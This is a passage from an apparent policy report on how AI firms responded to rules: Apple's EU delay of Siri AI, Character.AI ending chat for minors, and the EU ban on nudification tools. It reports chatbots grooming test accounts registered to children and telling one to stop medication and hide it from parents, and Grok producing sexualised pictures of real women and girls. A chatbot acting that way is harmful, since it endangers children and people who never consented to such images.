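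The argument assumes that Apple had a lawful way to launch. In principle it could have opened the same features to rivals, but this was probably impossible in September 2026 because the interface did not exist. MacTechNews finds the 18-month estimate fairly believable, since the Trusted System Agent needs a new layer of permissions throughout the operating system. Launching anyway carried a large legal risk, because the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, and Apple's turnover exceeds $400 billion. Apple could hardly have claimed a misunderstanding, since it had just asked for an exemption and been refused.

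Gurman's side can answer that Apple brought this on itself. The Commission began spelling out in September 2024 how Apple must open iOS to other companies' devices, so Apple had ample warning that it would have to open new system features too. MacTechNews asks why the company did not build for this from the start. mobiFlip adds that Apple could have launched without some of the extras, as Google does with its Gemini assistant. Apple held back the whole package, including its writing tools and an app for revisiting old conversations, which seem less likely to need deep access to the phone. Withholding those parts is the best evidence for the bargaining argument, although they may depend on the rest more than an outsider can tell.

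Apple must also expect customers to blame EU regulators, and the regulators to care. It named the DMA as the cause in the headline of its June statement, and Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the way Apple communicated the delay more remarkable than the delay itself. Three days after the announcement, Markeviciute (2026) wrote that it had turned the DMA from a debate among Brussels insiders into a consumer issue. So the pressure was real, but there is little sign that it worked, as the Commission had made no public concession by early November.

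The last premise is that the delay costs Apple less than a softer rule would be worth. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales last year, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, though Apple counts India, the Middle East and Africa in that region. Only the purchases that depend on Siri AI are at risk, while a softer rule could help with many future features. Apple says EU law has also forced it to delay live translation on AirPods and a way to control an iPhone from a Mac. The premise is plausible, but nobody outside Apple can calculate the cost of the delay or the value of a softer rule.

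Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, denied that the delay was meant to be "punitive" and said the company had "worked very hard to try to avoid this outcome", according to Gadget Hacks, citing The Verge. The charge that Apple used the delay as leverage is slightly different, because a firm can do that without wanting to punish anyone.

Legal risk and bargaining probably both played a part in Apple's decision to hold the product back. Apple could not lawfully launch in September because it had not prepared the access it owed rivals, and it then publicly used that position to bargain.

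### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Apple's engineering records would be the most useful evidence. If work on the Trusted System Agent began long before June 2026 and proved difficult, the legal explanation would be more plausible. If it began only when the Commission refused to wait, Apple had apparently been counting on an exemption.

Whether Apple wants formal guidance would also be evidence of its motive. In the DMA's "specification proceedings", the Commission has six months to set out exactly what a gatekeeper must do, and the result carries no fine. A firm that mainly feared fines should welcome such instructions, while one that hoped for a softer rule might prefer to keep talking to the Commission.

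The Commission opened proceedings of this kind with Google in January 2026, over how Android should let rival assistants do what Gemini can. In April it sent Google draft measures that would let a rival assistant send an email through the user's preferred app or order food. Google's assistant was already on the market throughout. This suggests that launching first does not lead straight to a fine, though Apple would have taken a bigger risk by launching after an explicit refusal.

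The terms on which Siri AI eventually launches in the EU may show why Apple held it back. If it comes with working interfaces for rivals, the law was probably the obstacle, and the rule will have achieved its purpose. If the Commission accepts the staged plan it rejected in June, withholding the product will have worked as leverage. If Siri AI arrives in its finished form and neither side has changed its position, mobiFlip's explanation would deserve another look.

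Gurman compares the case with Apple Intelligence, Apple's earlier set of AI features, which also reached the EU later than other markets, with iOS 18.4 in spring 2025. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, treats the Siri AI delay as a repeat. A repeated delay alone is not evidence of bargaining, because a firm with a recurring legal problem would also delay repeatedly. The precedent would support Gurman only if regulators had made concessions before the release.

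### Delays over competition, privacy and safety

Apple's decision to hold Siri AI back from the European Union is weak evidence of how a firm would act if its own product were dangerous. Apple offers the assistant to Americans, and the Commission says it wants Europeans to have it too. The danger Apple describes comes from the access the law would give other companies' assistants. Apple has therefore shown that it will hold back a product it considers safe when launching it would mean sharing access with competitors.

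Privacy disputes concern harm from the product itself, but a firm can often resolve them without making the product less capable, as OpenAI largely did in Italy by adding notices, forms and an age gate. When a product is delayed over safety, the firm may have no such remedy, because the capability that worries the regulator can be the one customers are paying for. For example, Mythos 5's ability to find software flaws was useful to both defenders and attackers.

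Public pressure is probably less effective in a safety dispute than in a competition dispute. Apple can tell customers that a competition regulator is keeping a good product from them without making the product look worse. A firm that complains about a safety regulator has to repeat the regulator's doubts about its product, as Anthropic did when it disputed the danger of Fable 5.

Extra time also does different harm in each case. Eighteen more months to share access would have given Siri AI a head start that rivals might never make up. Extra time to meet safety duties, such as those in the AI Act that the EU postponed in 2026, leaves people exposed to the harms those duties were meant to prevent.

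## Removing a feature for minors only

On 25 November 2025 Character.AI, a Californian service on which people talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Adults kept it, so a minor who could pass for an adult could regain access. The effect of an age restriction therefore depends on how well the firm can identify minors. Doubao users had no such workaround after ByteDance switched companions off for everyone.

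### How a service works out a user's age

The cheapest way to identify minors is to ask users for their date of birth. Any child can get past this check by entering an earlier year, but it blocks very few adults, mainly those who mistype the date or gave a false one years ago.

A firm can also estimate age from behaviour. Character.AI built a model that considers which characters a user chooses, along with other information, according to a Verge report that appears in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Such a model will flag some adults with young tastes as minors and miss some teenagers with older tastes. It also has little data in the first minutes of a new account.

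Checking a face or an identity document is stricter. Software can estimate age from a selfie, but the estimate is least useful near the age limit because many 17-year-olds look 19 and vice versa. A document gives an exact date of birth, but some adults don't have one or won't upload it, and a teenager may be able to borrow someone else's.

Firms can combine these methods by estimating everyone's age and asking for proof only from those who appear to be minors. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults whom the system has moved to the teenage version can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction, not the user's selfie or document. This kind of appeal corrects only the mistake of treating an adult as a child, because a child treated as an adult has no reason to complain. OpenAI also stops predicting the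 age of anyone who has verified, so a teenager who passed the check as an adult would probably keep adult access.

Even a fairly accurate model for identifying minors would make many mistakes on a large service. Character.AI had about 20 million users in October 2025, about 10% of them minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that a model flagged 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and wrongly flag 900,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. The firm could flag fewer adults by raising the model's threshold, but it would then miss more minors.

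Few measured error rates exist for these checks in everyday use. The nearest evidence comes from Australia, which bars under-16s from holding social media accounts. An evaluation by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, found that three months after the ban began, most under-16s who had held accounts had kept them or made new ones. eSafety says this was mainly because the platforms had not put effective age checks in place. The result covers whole platforms, so it doesn't show which method failed.

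### Character.AI under pressure

Sewell Setzer III, a Character.AI user, died by suicide at the age of 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in 2024, claiming that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the summary in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Another suit alleged that a chatbot had suggested to a teenager that he kill his parents. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general cited that suit in a letter to AI firms, accusing companies of "inability or apathy toward basic obligations to protect children" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

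Pressure increased in September, when the Federal Trade Commission opened inquiries into chatbot companies and Garcia testified before Congress. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) also published tests in which researchers used Character.AI through accounts registered to children and logged 296 instances of grooming or sexual exploitation and 58 of harm related to mental health. In one instance, a chatbot told a researcher posing as a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. The tests show that the existing filters let through a lot of harmful content, but because the researchers were looking for harm, their counts don't measure how often an ordinary teenager would encounter it.

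Character.AI announced the restriction on 29 October 2025, a day after US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. It immediately limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks until chat ended. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was working on other things for teenagers to do, such as making videos, stories and streams with characters.

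Teenagers had nearly four weeks to get used to the loss, compared with twelve days on Doubao and six on Qwen. The replacements were not close substitutes. The Verge reported that the chief executive admitted users spent far less time on them than on chat. Minors could still keep their accounts and use the remaining features, so SiliconANGLE overstated the change when it said they would "leave the app".

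The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is close to the reasoning behind China's rules on emotional dependence, and it is a notable concession for a firm to make about its main product. Futurism points out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, called the change "a very bold step" and declined to discuss the suits.

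The senators' bill is very unlikely to have produced the decision overnight, since Character.AI already had an age model to announce. The lawsuits and inquiries had gone on for much longer and gave the company a strong financial reason to act. It had kept chat open to teenagers for about a year after Garcia sued.

### Whether minors could still chat

Critics, including Garcia, immediately asked how the company would check ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). CBS News reported that *60 Minutes* tried the service in December 2025 and found it easy to lie about one's age and reach the adult version, which still had chat. Kentucky's attorney general also alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that children could still reach open-ended chat with a false birthdate (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026).

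The 60 Minutes test shows that the date-of-birth question was a weak barrier. It provides less evidence about the behavioural model, which might have flagged a real teenager after a week of conversations. The testers were presumably adults, so a good model would not have flagged them.

Guides for parents disagree about whether Character.AI later began checking users' ages. Internet Matters, a British online safety group, says users must take a selfie before they can chat and may have to provide further proof. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says there is no age verification and that users can easily enter a false age. One of the guides may be out of date, or the company may have introduced checks at different times in different countries. The second explanation has some support from eSafety, the Australian regulator, which reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian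 users only in early 2026, after eSafety had demanded information about the company's safeguards.

For at least some users, Character.AI started checking ages properly only after it announced the end of teenage chat. In between, the restriction mainly affected teenagers who had given their real age.

### What the law required

No US federal or state law in force on 25 November 2025 required Character.AI to remove chat for everyone under 18. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect on 5 November, requires operators to have a way of detecting when users express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. These duties apply to users of all ages, and the law does not ban companions for minors or require age checks.

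California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, as enacted lets minors keep using companion chatbots and doesn't require operators to find out users' ages. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue.

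The extra duties depend on an operator knowing that a user is a minor, so an operator that never investigates ages has fewer of them. Once an operator builds an age model, it can identify which users are probably minors, and may find it simpler to remove chat for them than to maintain a separate version. The duties in Colorado's privacy law also apply to platforms that wilfully disregard signs that a user is under 18. *Too Much Chatter*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a stricter companion bill from 2025 that would have required businesses, from 2027, to make a reasonable determination that a user was not a child before allowing them to use a companion chatbot.

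Meta also barred minors from its AI chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Neither SB 243 nor the New York law required that. The attorneys general had singled Meta out for criticism in their August letter, so it too acted under pressure. But Meta had much less to lose, because it added its characters to social networks that teenagers use for other reasons, whereas Character.AI's characters are its product.

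In Australia, a demand for information from the regulator, eSafety, seems to have been enough to change several companies' behaviour. eSafety sent notices to four companion services in October 2025 and found that none had robust age checks between July and September of that year. Besides Character.AI's changes, Chai began requiring a subscription for its companions, and Nomi promised further age checks. eSafety says Chub AI blocked its whole service in Australia, so adults there lost access too.

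These changes came before or around the time binding duties took effect. Australia's codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026, with penalties of up to A$54.6 million, according to The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*. The codes require safeguards against harmful material such as content about self-harm, but they don't require firms to end all companion chat for minors. China, by contrast, forbids providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

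### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not mention the restriction on minors.

Character.AI was losing money long before it restricted anyone. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that, by the company's account, the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats his figures from the court papers. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. The company described its losses of $8–9 million a month by August 2026 as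 an improvement.

Ending teenage chat may have reduced subscription and advertising income, but it also cut computing costs. Without figures for either, there is no basis for saying that the restriction caused the bankruptcy or even increased the losses.

On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and conversations, but that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. The sale needs approval from a court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. If it closes on these terms, teenagers who lost chat in 2025 will also lose their accounts. The buyer will presumably still receive the accounts and conversations of minors who lied about their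 age and were not detected.

The buyer says it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards. That matters because the company adopted the restriction largely by choice, and a new owner could lift it wherever no law or settlement requires it.

Removing teenagers from chat also did not erase what the company had already learned from them. On 20 November, a coalition of attorneys general asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. Jones, who wants the sale paused, argues that deleting minors' conversations would not prove that the contents were gone from the models. He cites a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission required WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy children's data and the algorithms built with it.

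### When a teenager uses a general assistant as a companion

Character.AI could easily remove chatting with characters because it was a distinct part of the service. By contrast, a teenager who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay may end up telling it about a breakup and come back every night to continue. The Educator reports that 20% of children ask AI assistants about their mental health and wellbeing. In his Senate testimony, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media cited both the Setzer case and a *New York Times* article about a suicidal teenager who had confided in ChatGPT (Torney (2025)).

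SB 243 may not separate companion chatbots from general assistants. It defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which could also describe a general assistant with memory.

A firm could remove several things from a teenager's account, with different side effects:

| What the firm removes | Effect on companionship | What else the teenager loses |
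|---|---|---|
| Romantic and sexual role-play | Ends the virtual partner but leaves the confidant | Very little |
| Lasting characters with names and personalities | Makes the assistant less like a particular person | Tutors and fictional characters built the same way |
| Memory between conversations | Breaks the continuity of the relationship | Help that takes account of earlier schoolwork |
| Long sessions | Limits how much time the relationship can take up | Long study sessions, unless the firm can tell them apart |
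| All conversation about feelings | Ends most companionship | Ordinary advice, and perhaps a referral to help in a crisis |

Removing memory would probably reduce dependence more than OpenAI's existing limits on romantic role-play, because it is harder to confide in a chatbot that doesn't retain yesterday's conversation. A determined teenager could still paste in a summary each evening, but many would not make the effort.

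Refusing to discuss feelings at all would be closest to what Character.AI did, and it is the hardest option to justify. A 15-year-old who mentions self-harm while asking about homework needs an answer and a way to reach a person. Both the New York law and SB 243 assume the chatbot will respond to such a message by referring the user to help.

Which feature a firm removes also affects how much it can rely on an uncertain age estimate. If it removes only romantic role-play, it can treat users whose age is unclear as minors, and the adults among them will lose little. Removing memory or personal advice takes away much of what wrongly flagged adults use the assistant for, so the firm will have more reason to give users whose age is unclear the adult version.

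## Keeping a feature after the deadline

In plain retention, a firm leaves a prohibited capability open to everyone after the deadline, so users don't have to lie to get access. By contrast, for months after Character.AI announced the end of teenage chat, a teenager could keep chatting by entering a false birthdate. A large test of how common plain retention is began on 2 December 2026, when the European Union banned AI tools that make realistic nude pictures of people without their consent. Nine of the ten most visited websites offering such tools were still online that day.

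### Defiance, silence, partial safeguards and doubt

Few firms openly defy a ban. A firm with staff or bank accounts in a country has little to gain from announcing that it will break the law there. DeepSeek came close when it left its website open to Italians despite Italy's January 2025 order, but it denied that European law applied to it.

Keeping the feature without making a statement is easier. Outsiders can't tell whether the firm has decided to ignore the rule, has never heard of it or is still working on a fix. A small website with an anonymous owner can stay silent for a long time because nobody knows whom to ask.

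A firm can also add a warning, a checkbox or a weak filter and then present the capability as removed. Only testing the product can show what it still does. This may be legal, since some rules require only reasonable safeguards and no filter blocks everything.

Finally, a firm may honestly doubt that the rule covers it. This may be true of the Illinois app makers who said they would wait until the therapy ban was clearer. A claim of doubt is more believable when specialists also disagree about the rule, as they do in Illinois, than when the firm advertises exactly what the rule forbids. A regulator's guidance can resolve honest doubt, but it won't change the behaviour of a firm that understood the rule from the start.

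### What the EU banned

A "nudification" tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of them naked. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) describes services that ask only for an email address and a normal portrait, and offer the first few pictures free.

The push for a ban came after users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised pictures of real women and children, though services that make such pictures had been spreading for years. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* calls the ban "direct fallout" from that scandal and credits a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament. Lawmakers reached a political deal on 11 March 2026, and the final law followed in July. Companies then had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

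The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the list of banned practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers any AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and given for that particular picture or recording.

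Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, regardless of consent. The only exception is for people whom national law allows to make such material, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

Both prohibitions apply to putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A user breaks them only by using a system to make the forbidden material on purpose. Getting such a picture by accident is not a violation, nor is using a badly protected image generator to draw landscapes.

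The regulation's preamble describes a narrower ban than the word "nudification" suggests. It defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks and female breasts. The ban therefore doesn't cover a realistic picture that puts a woman in a bikini if it reveals none of these, nor does it cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. Editing an already intimate picture is banned only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity, so brightening the image is allowed.

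Koever explains that the ban covers both websites built for undressing people and general image generators and chatbots that people can use for this. In the general tools, only the part that produces the forbidden content is illegal, so a company like OpenAI or Google can keep selling its image generator as long as it stops this use.

### How good a safeguard has to be

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. Offering a system built for something else also breaks the ban if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

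Recital 12, a paragraph of the preamble, gives examples of those safeguards. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and generated images, restrict what users may do, detect abuse and act on complaints. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them.

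The two texts are in some tension. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital requires only a sufficient reduction, and neither gives a number. If a service receives a million forbidden requests a month, a filter that stops 99% of them still lets through 10,000 pictures a month, each of which may show a real person. A regulator could call that filter state of the art or unreliable, and find support in the regulation for either view.

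Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, saw this problem in March, when lawmakers were still negotiating. They pointed out that no safeguard can prevent every such picture and that the proposals gave little detail about which measures would be enough. They wanted providers to be required to explain how their safeguards work, in a form that independent technologists could test. The word "demonstrably" in the final recital partly meets this demand, but the recital does not specify who should see the demonstration.

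Koever gives OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that block requests to show a person naked, but adds that users can get round those blocks. If even the leading companies' filters are imperfect, a smaller firm with a similar filter can argue that it has done what the law requires.

Websites built to undress people can't rely on this argument, because the forbidden pictures are what they sell. They might instead use consent as a defence. Under Recital 12, a system intended for such pictures should reach users in a way that lets the provider reliably collect and prove the consent of the person shown. This is difficult because the person in the photograph is usually not the one using the website. The provider might have to contact that person and check their identity, and Seck and Maier warn that identity checks carry privacy risks, particularly for sex workers.

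The European Commission published draft guidelines on both prohibitions the day the bans took effect and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore had to meet the deadline without final guidance. Even the final guidelines may not settle what the law requires. The Commission calls its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's other banned practices non-binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

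This leaves the maker of a general image generator some room for honest doubt about whether its filter is good enough, but much less for a website that advertises removing clothes from anyone's photograph.

### Nine of the ten largest sites

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked the ten leading nudification sites on behalf of Green members of the European Parliament and found nine still online on the afternoon of 2 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down.

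*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports the same result from that morning for visitors in Germany and Italy. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the traffic figures match and the article's co-author, Benjamin Shultz, also holds a fellowship at Agora. The Greens wanted quick enforcement and had a reason to publicise a bad result, but anyone with a browser could have repeated the check.

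The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, about 6.3 million of them from the EU. One person can make many visits, and a visit may not produce a picture. The figures also predate the ban, so they can't show whether use fell afterwards.

A site that is still online may be complying with the law, since it could have added safeguards instead of closing. Mantzarlis found that the sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have consent. A checkbox seems unlikely to satisfy recital 12, because it is the user who ticks it, and the woman in the photograph may never learn that the picture exists.

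The reporters then tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph, to avoid using a real person's picture without consent. None of the sites rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

The test is good evidence that the sites worked but weak evidence that they broke the new law, because the ban protects only identifiable people and the woman in the test picture did not exist. In principle, a site could recognise artificial faces and apply its checks only to real ones. That seems very unlikely for a business that asks customers to tick a box, but the test can't rule it out. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators could demand to see how the sites process uploaded photographs, or that the law could protect testers who use pictures volunteers have donated for the purpose.

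Most of the nine sites probably presented partial safeguards as compliance. Some may have had their checkboxes long before the ban, and those would be better classed as cases of silence. None of the sites is a case of honest doubt, because they offer to remove people's clothes, and many also let users choose sex acts from a menu and turn the photograph into a video.

All of this evidence comes from the first day, before national authorities had time to investigate anyone, and some of the sites may yet close. The Austrian Green politician Lena Schilling, a past target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Her warning about the coming months is fair, but it is too early to know whether it will prove right. The closure of the Estonian site may mean that firms under an EU country's law are easier to bring into compliance, though a single site could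 have closed for other reasons.

Sites can also stay online while fewer people use them to harm others. Shultz's *Who Gets Deepfaked?* gives preliminary results from a search of two dozen sites that host deepfakes for the names of about 2,200 members of parliament from eight democracies. Women were far more likely to appear than men. Legislators were less likely to appear in countries with explicit laws against this kind of abuse, which Shultz interprets as a sign that such laws deter people.

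The finding is encouraging but doesn't yet support strong conclusions. Countries that pass such laws may differ in other ways, such as how well known their politicians are abroad. Many existing laws punish people who make or share a picture, whereas the EU has now banned the tool. People who would fear prosecution themselves may not care whether the website they use is legal.

### How people reach the sites

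On 2 December the European Commission also sent formal requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request is not an accusation, but these companies have EU offices and respond to official letters, which can't be assumed of a nudification site.

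The Commission says app stores are often the main way users reach these tools. Other evidence points more to the web. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch group that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores aimed specifically at making nude pictures, but an ordinary Google search immediately brought up lists promoting nudification websites. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* also reports that obvious nudification tools were hard to find in the two stores.

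Shultz, however, writes that new nudify apps keep appearing in the stores, and thinks the stores should stop trusting the descriptions of face-swap apps. Both accounts can be true if the remaining apps are presented as something else. An app that is offered for swapping faces for fun but can also generate a nude image of a classmate is a case of relabelling, and a search for "nudify" won't find it.

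Meta blocks searches for such words and has sued one provider for advertising on its platforms, according to Marsh. But on the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis reported finding ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites. In an earlier investigation, Shultz and colleagues found thousands of Facebook ads for such apps with invented or unverifiable names where EU law requires the ad's beneficiary and payer to be named. Ads aimed at Singapore and Taiwan had more believable entries, and most of those advertisers were in Southeast Asia. Meta could apparently get better information when it asked properly.

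The sites also depend on mainstream companies to run. Mantzarlis names Cloudflare and Google, and finds that at least two of the sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Alibaba could remove companions from its own Qwen chatbot in July, but it can't switch off copies of the model that other people run.

### Grok and the pictures outside the ban

The scandal that led to the ban began after X gave Grok, a hosted product, the ability to edit pictures in late December 2025. Users made and shared large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and girls on X. Many showed real people, including children, in bikinis. Marsh reports that X blamed users for what they had typed and did not accept that its safeguards had failed.

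Because Grok runs on its owner's servers, X could have switched the feature off for everyone, as Tencent and Alibaba later did with companions. But no law set a date for doing so, so X was not strictly keeping a capability after a deadline. X was already subject to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before launch. Given how quickly the pictures spread, Seck and Maier think X more than likely made no such assessment in good faith. European authorities opened investigations almost immediately under that Act and the GDPR.

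The new ban would not cover all the pictures that caused the outrage. Seck and Maier noted in March that pictures of women in bikinis might fall outside the proposals, and the final recital confirms that realistic pictures are outside the ban if they reveal no intimate parts. A firm's image editor could therefore comply fully with the law and still let users humiliate a colleague by putting her in a bikini. Pictures of children fall under separate rules on child sexual abuse material, which don't depend on the same list of body parts. Anyone testing Grok against the ban has to distinguish pictures that shock the public from pictures that are illegal, and a successful test on bikinis is little evidence about nudity.

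X has also made it hard for researchers to check its platform. In June 2025 the German group AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to find accounts that promote nudification tools. X refused with the same text it had sent to many other researchers. At the end of that year the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

AlgorithmWatch nevertheless found accounts that advertised such tools, ranked them and ran competitions for free credits. Some account names openly mentioned undressing people. When AlgorithmWatch reported one advertisement, X replied that the post broke none of its rules. Marsh expected X to adjust Grok after the scandal, as it had done after an earlier one, but to leave these accounts alone. A better filter on Grok would not protect women from people who find other tools through posts on X.

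### Providers that blocked a country

Some nudification services do leave a country when a regulator intervenes. In September 2025 eSafety, the Australian regulator, officially warned a UK-based company that ran three of the world's most widely used services, telling it to deal with users who were making child sexual exploitation material. In response, the company withdrew all three from Australia, where they had been receiving around 100,000 visits a month, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*.

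This was a geofence. If the warning concerned only material involving children, it was also over-compliance. The company may have had no reliable way to tell pictures of 17-year-olds from pictures of 19-year-olds. It could also have decided that 100,000 visits were not worth a legal fight.

A country block doesn't stop people abroad from making pictures of residents, but that matters less here because the Australian cases that worried eSafety happened in schools. A boy who makes a fake nude of a girl in his class is normally in the same country, so a block on Australian users applies to him. eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expected a "tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren harmed. That was a forecast, and the number of visits to the three services before the block doesn't show how many users moved to another site or disguised their location.

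In a similar case in the United Kingdom, the communications regulator Ofcom began investigating whether a nudification site was using proper age checks to keep children away from adult content. The provider soon blocked visitors with UK network addresses. Ofcom took the block into account but still fined the provider £50,000 for the missing age checks, and a further £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information.

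In both cases a regulator had contacted a particular company, but on 2 December most of the sites in the EU check probably had only a legal deadline to respond to. That difference may explain much of the gap between the Australian and European results, though regulators are also more likely to publicise a provider that left than one that ignored them. Checking the ten sites again once European authorities have written to them would give a better comparison.

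### Image tools on Hugging Face

Blocking a website doesn't stop other sites from using the same software. Much of that software is on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and run them as public web tools called Spaces. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools there, and seven undressed a woman in an image in response to a short, plain request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited moderated their own output.

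AI Forensics also set up a Space that looked like an image editor but produced no pictures and only recorded users' requests. It logged more than a thousand in one week. Nearly three quarters were sexual, and 83% of those, roughly 600, were attempts to undress the person in an uploaded photograph. Women made up 95% of the targets. Almost 7% of the sexual requests concerned a child.

These figures are alarming because nobody had advertised the Space for adult use. But they probably overstate how often people use image editors for adult purposes in general, because the study measured demand in a place where users refused elsewhere are likely to end up. Someone who wants to remove a lamp post from a holiday photograph can use ChatGPT, and so has less reason to try an unknown tool on Hugging Face than someone whom ChatGPT has refused.

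The EU ban covers any "AI system", so its wording does not support The Next Web's argument that it misses these tools because it aims at apps. A Space that undresses people on a plain request does so reproducibly and without technical modification. If it also has no safeguards, it looks like a clear breach by whoever provides it. A bare file of model weights, which a user must download and set up, is a harder case.

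It is less clear who has to act. Hugging Face's rules forbid non-consensual sexual imagery, but it did not build most of the tools, and defenders of open software say that holding it responsible would make every cloud provider responsible for its customers' behaviour. The recital partly accommodates this view by letting regulators consider how a system was released, including as open source, when they judge what corrections are reasonable. Koever reports that a person who removes the safeguards from an open model is treated as the maker of a new system and is responsible for it. AlgorithmWatch had warned lawmakers against making the original developers liable for every conceivable misuse, since only the largest companies could bear that risk.

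The audit tested Hugging Face earlier in 2026, before the ban took effect, so it doesn't show what users could do after the deadline. Biometric Update reports that Hugging Face changed its terms of service after a warning from eSafety. But the terms already banned this imagery when AI Forensics found so few working safeguards, and stricter terms alone would not change the tools. Repeating the same requests on the same Spaces now would show whether anything has changed.

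### Bans that outsiders cannot test

Journalists could check the nudification sites in a morning because the sites are open to the public, unlike most AI used inside companies. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. If a call centre used software to score how irritated its staff sound, the employer and the supplier would know about it, but the staff might not.

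If a supplier replaces the word "emotion" on its website with "conversation quality", an outsider can't tell whether it has removed the feature or only renamed it. Finding out would take access to the software itself, or contracts and testimony from people who work with it. A lack of known violations is therefore poor evidence that employers have obeyed.

Rules that require companies to publish something have a similar gap, though they seem easier to check. New York City requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. Anyone can look for the audit on an employer's website, but a missing audit does not prove a breach. The employer may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way the law does not cover, because the duty applies only when the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. The employer makes that judgement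 first, usually in private. To find out whether the employer broke the law, an inspector would have to ask what software it uses and how much its recruiters rely on the result.

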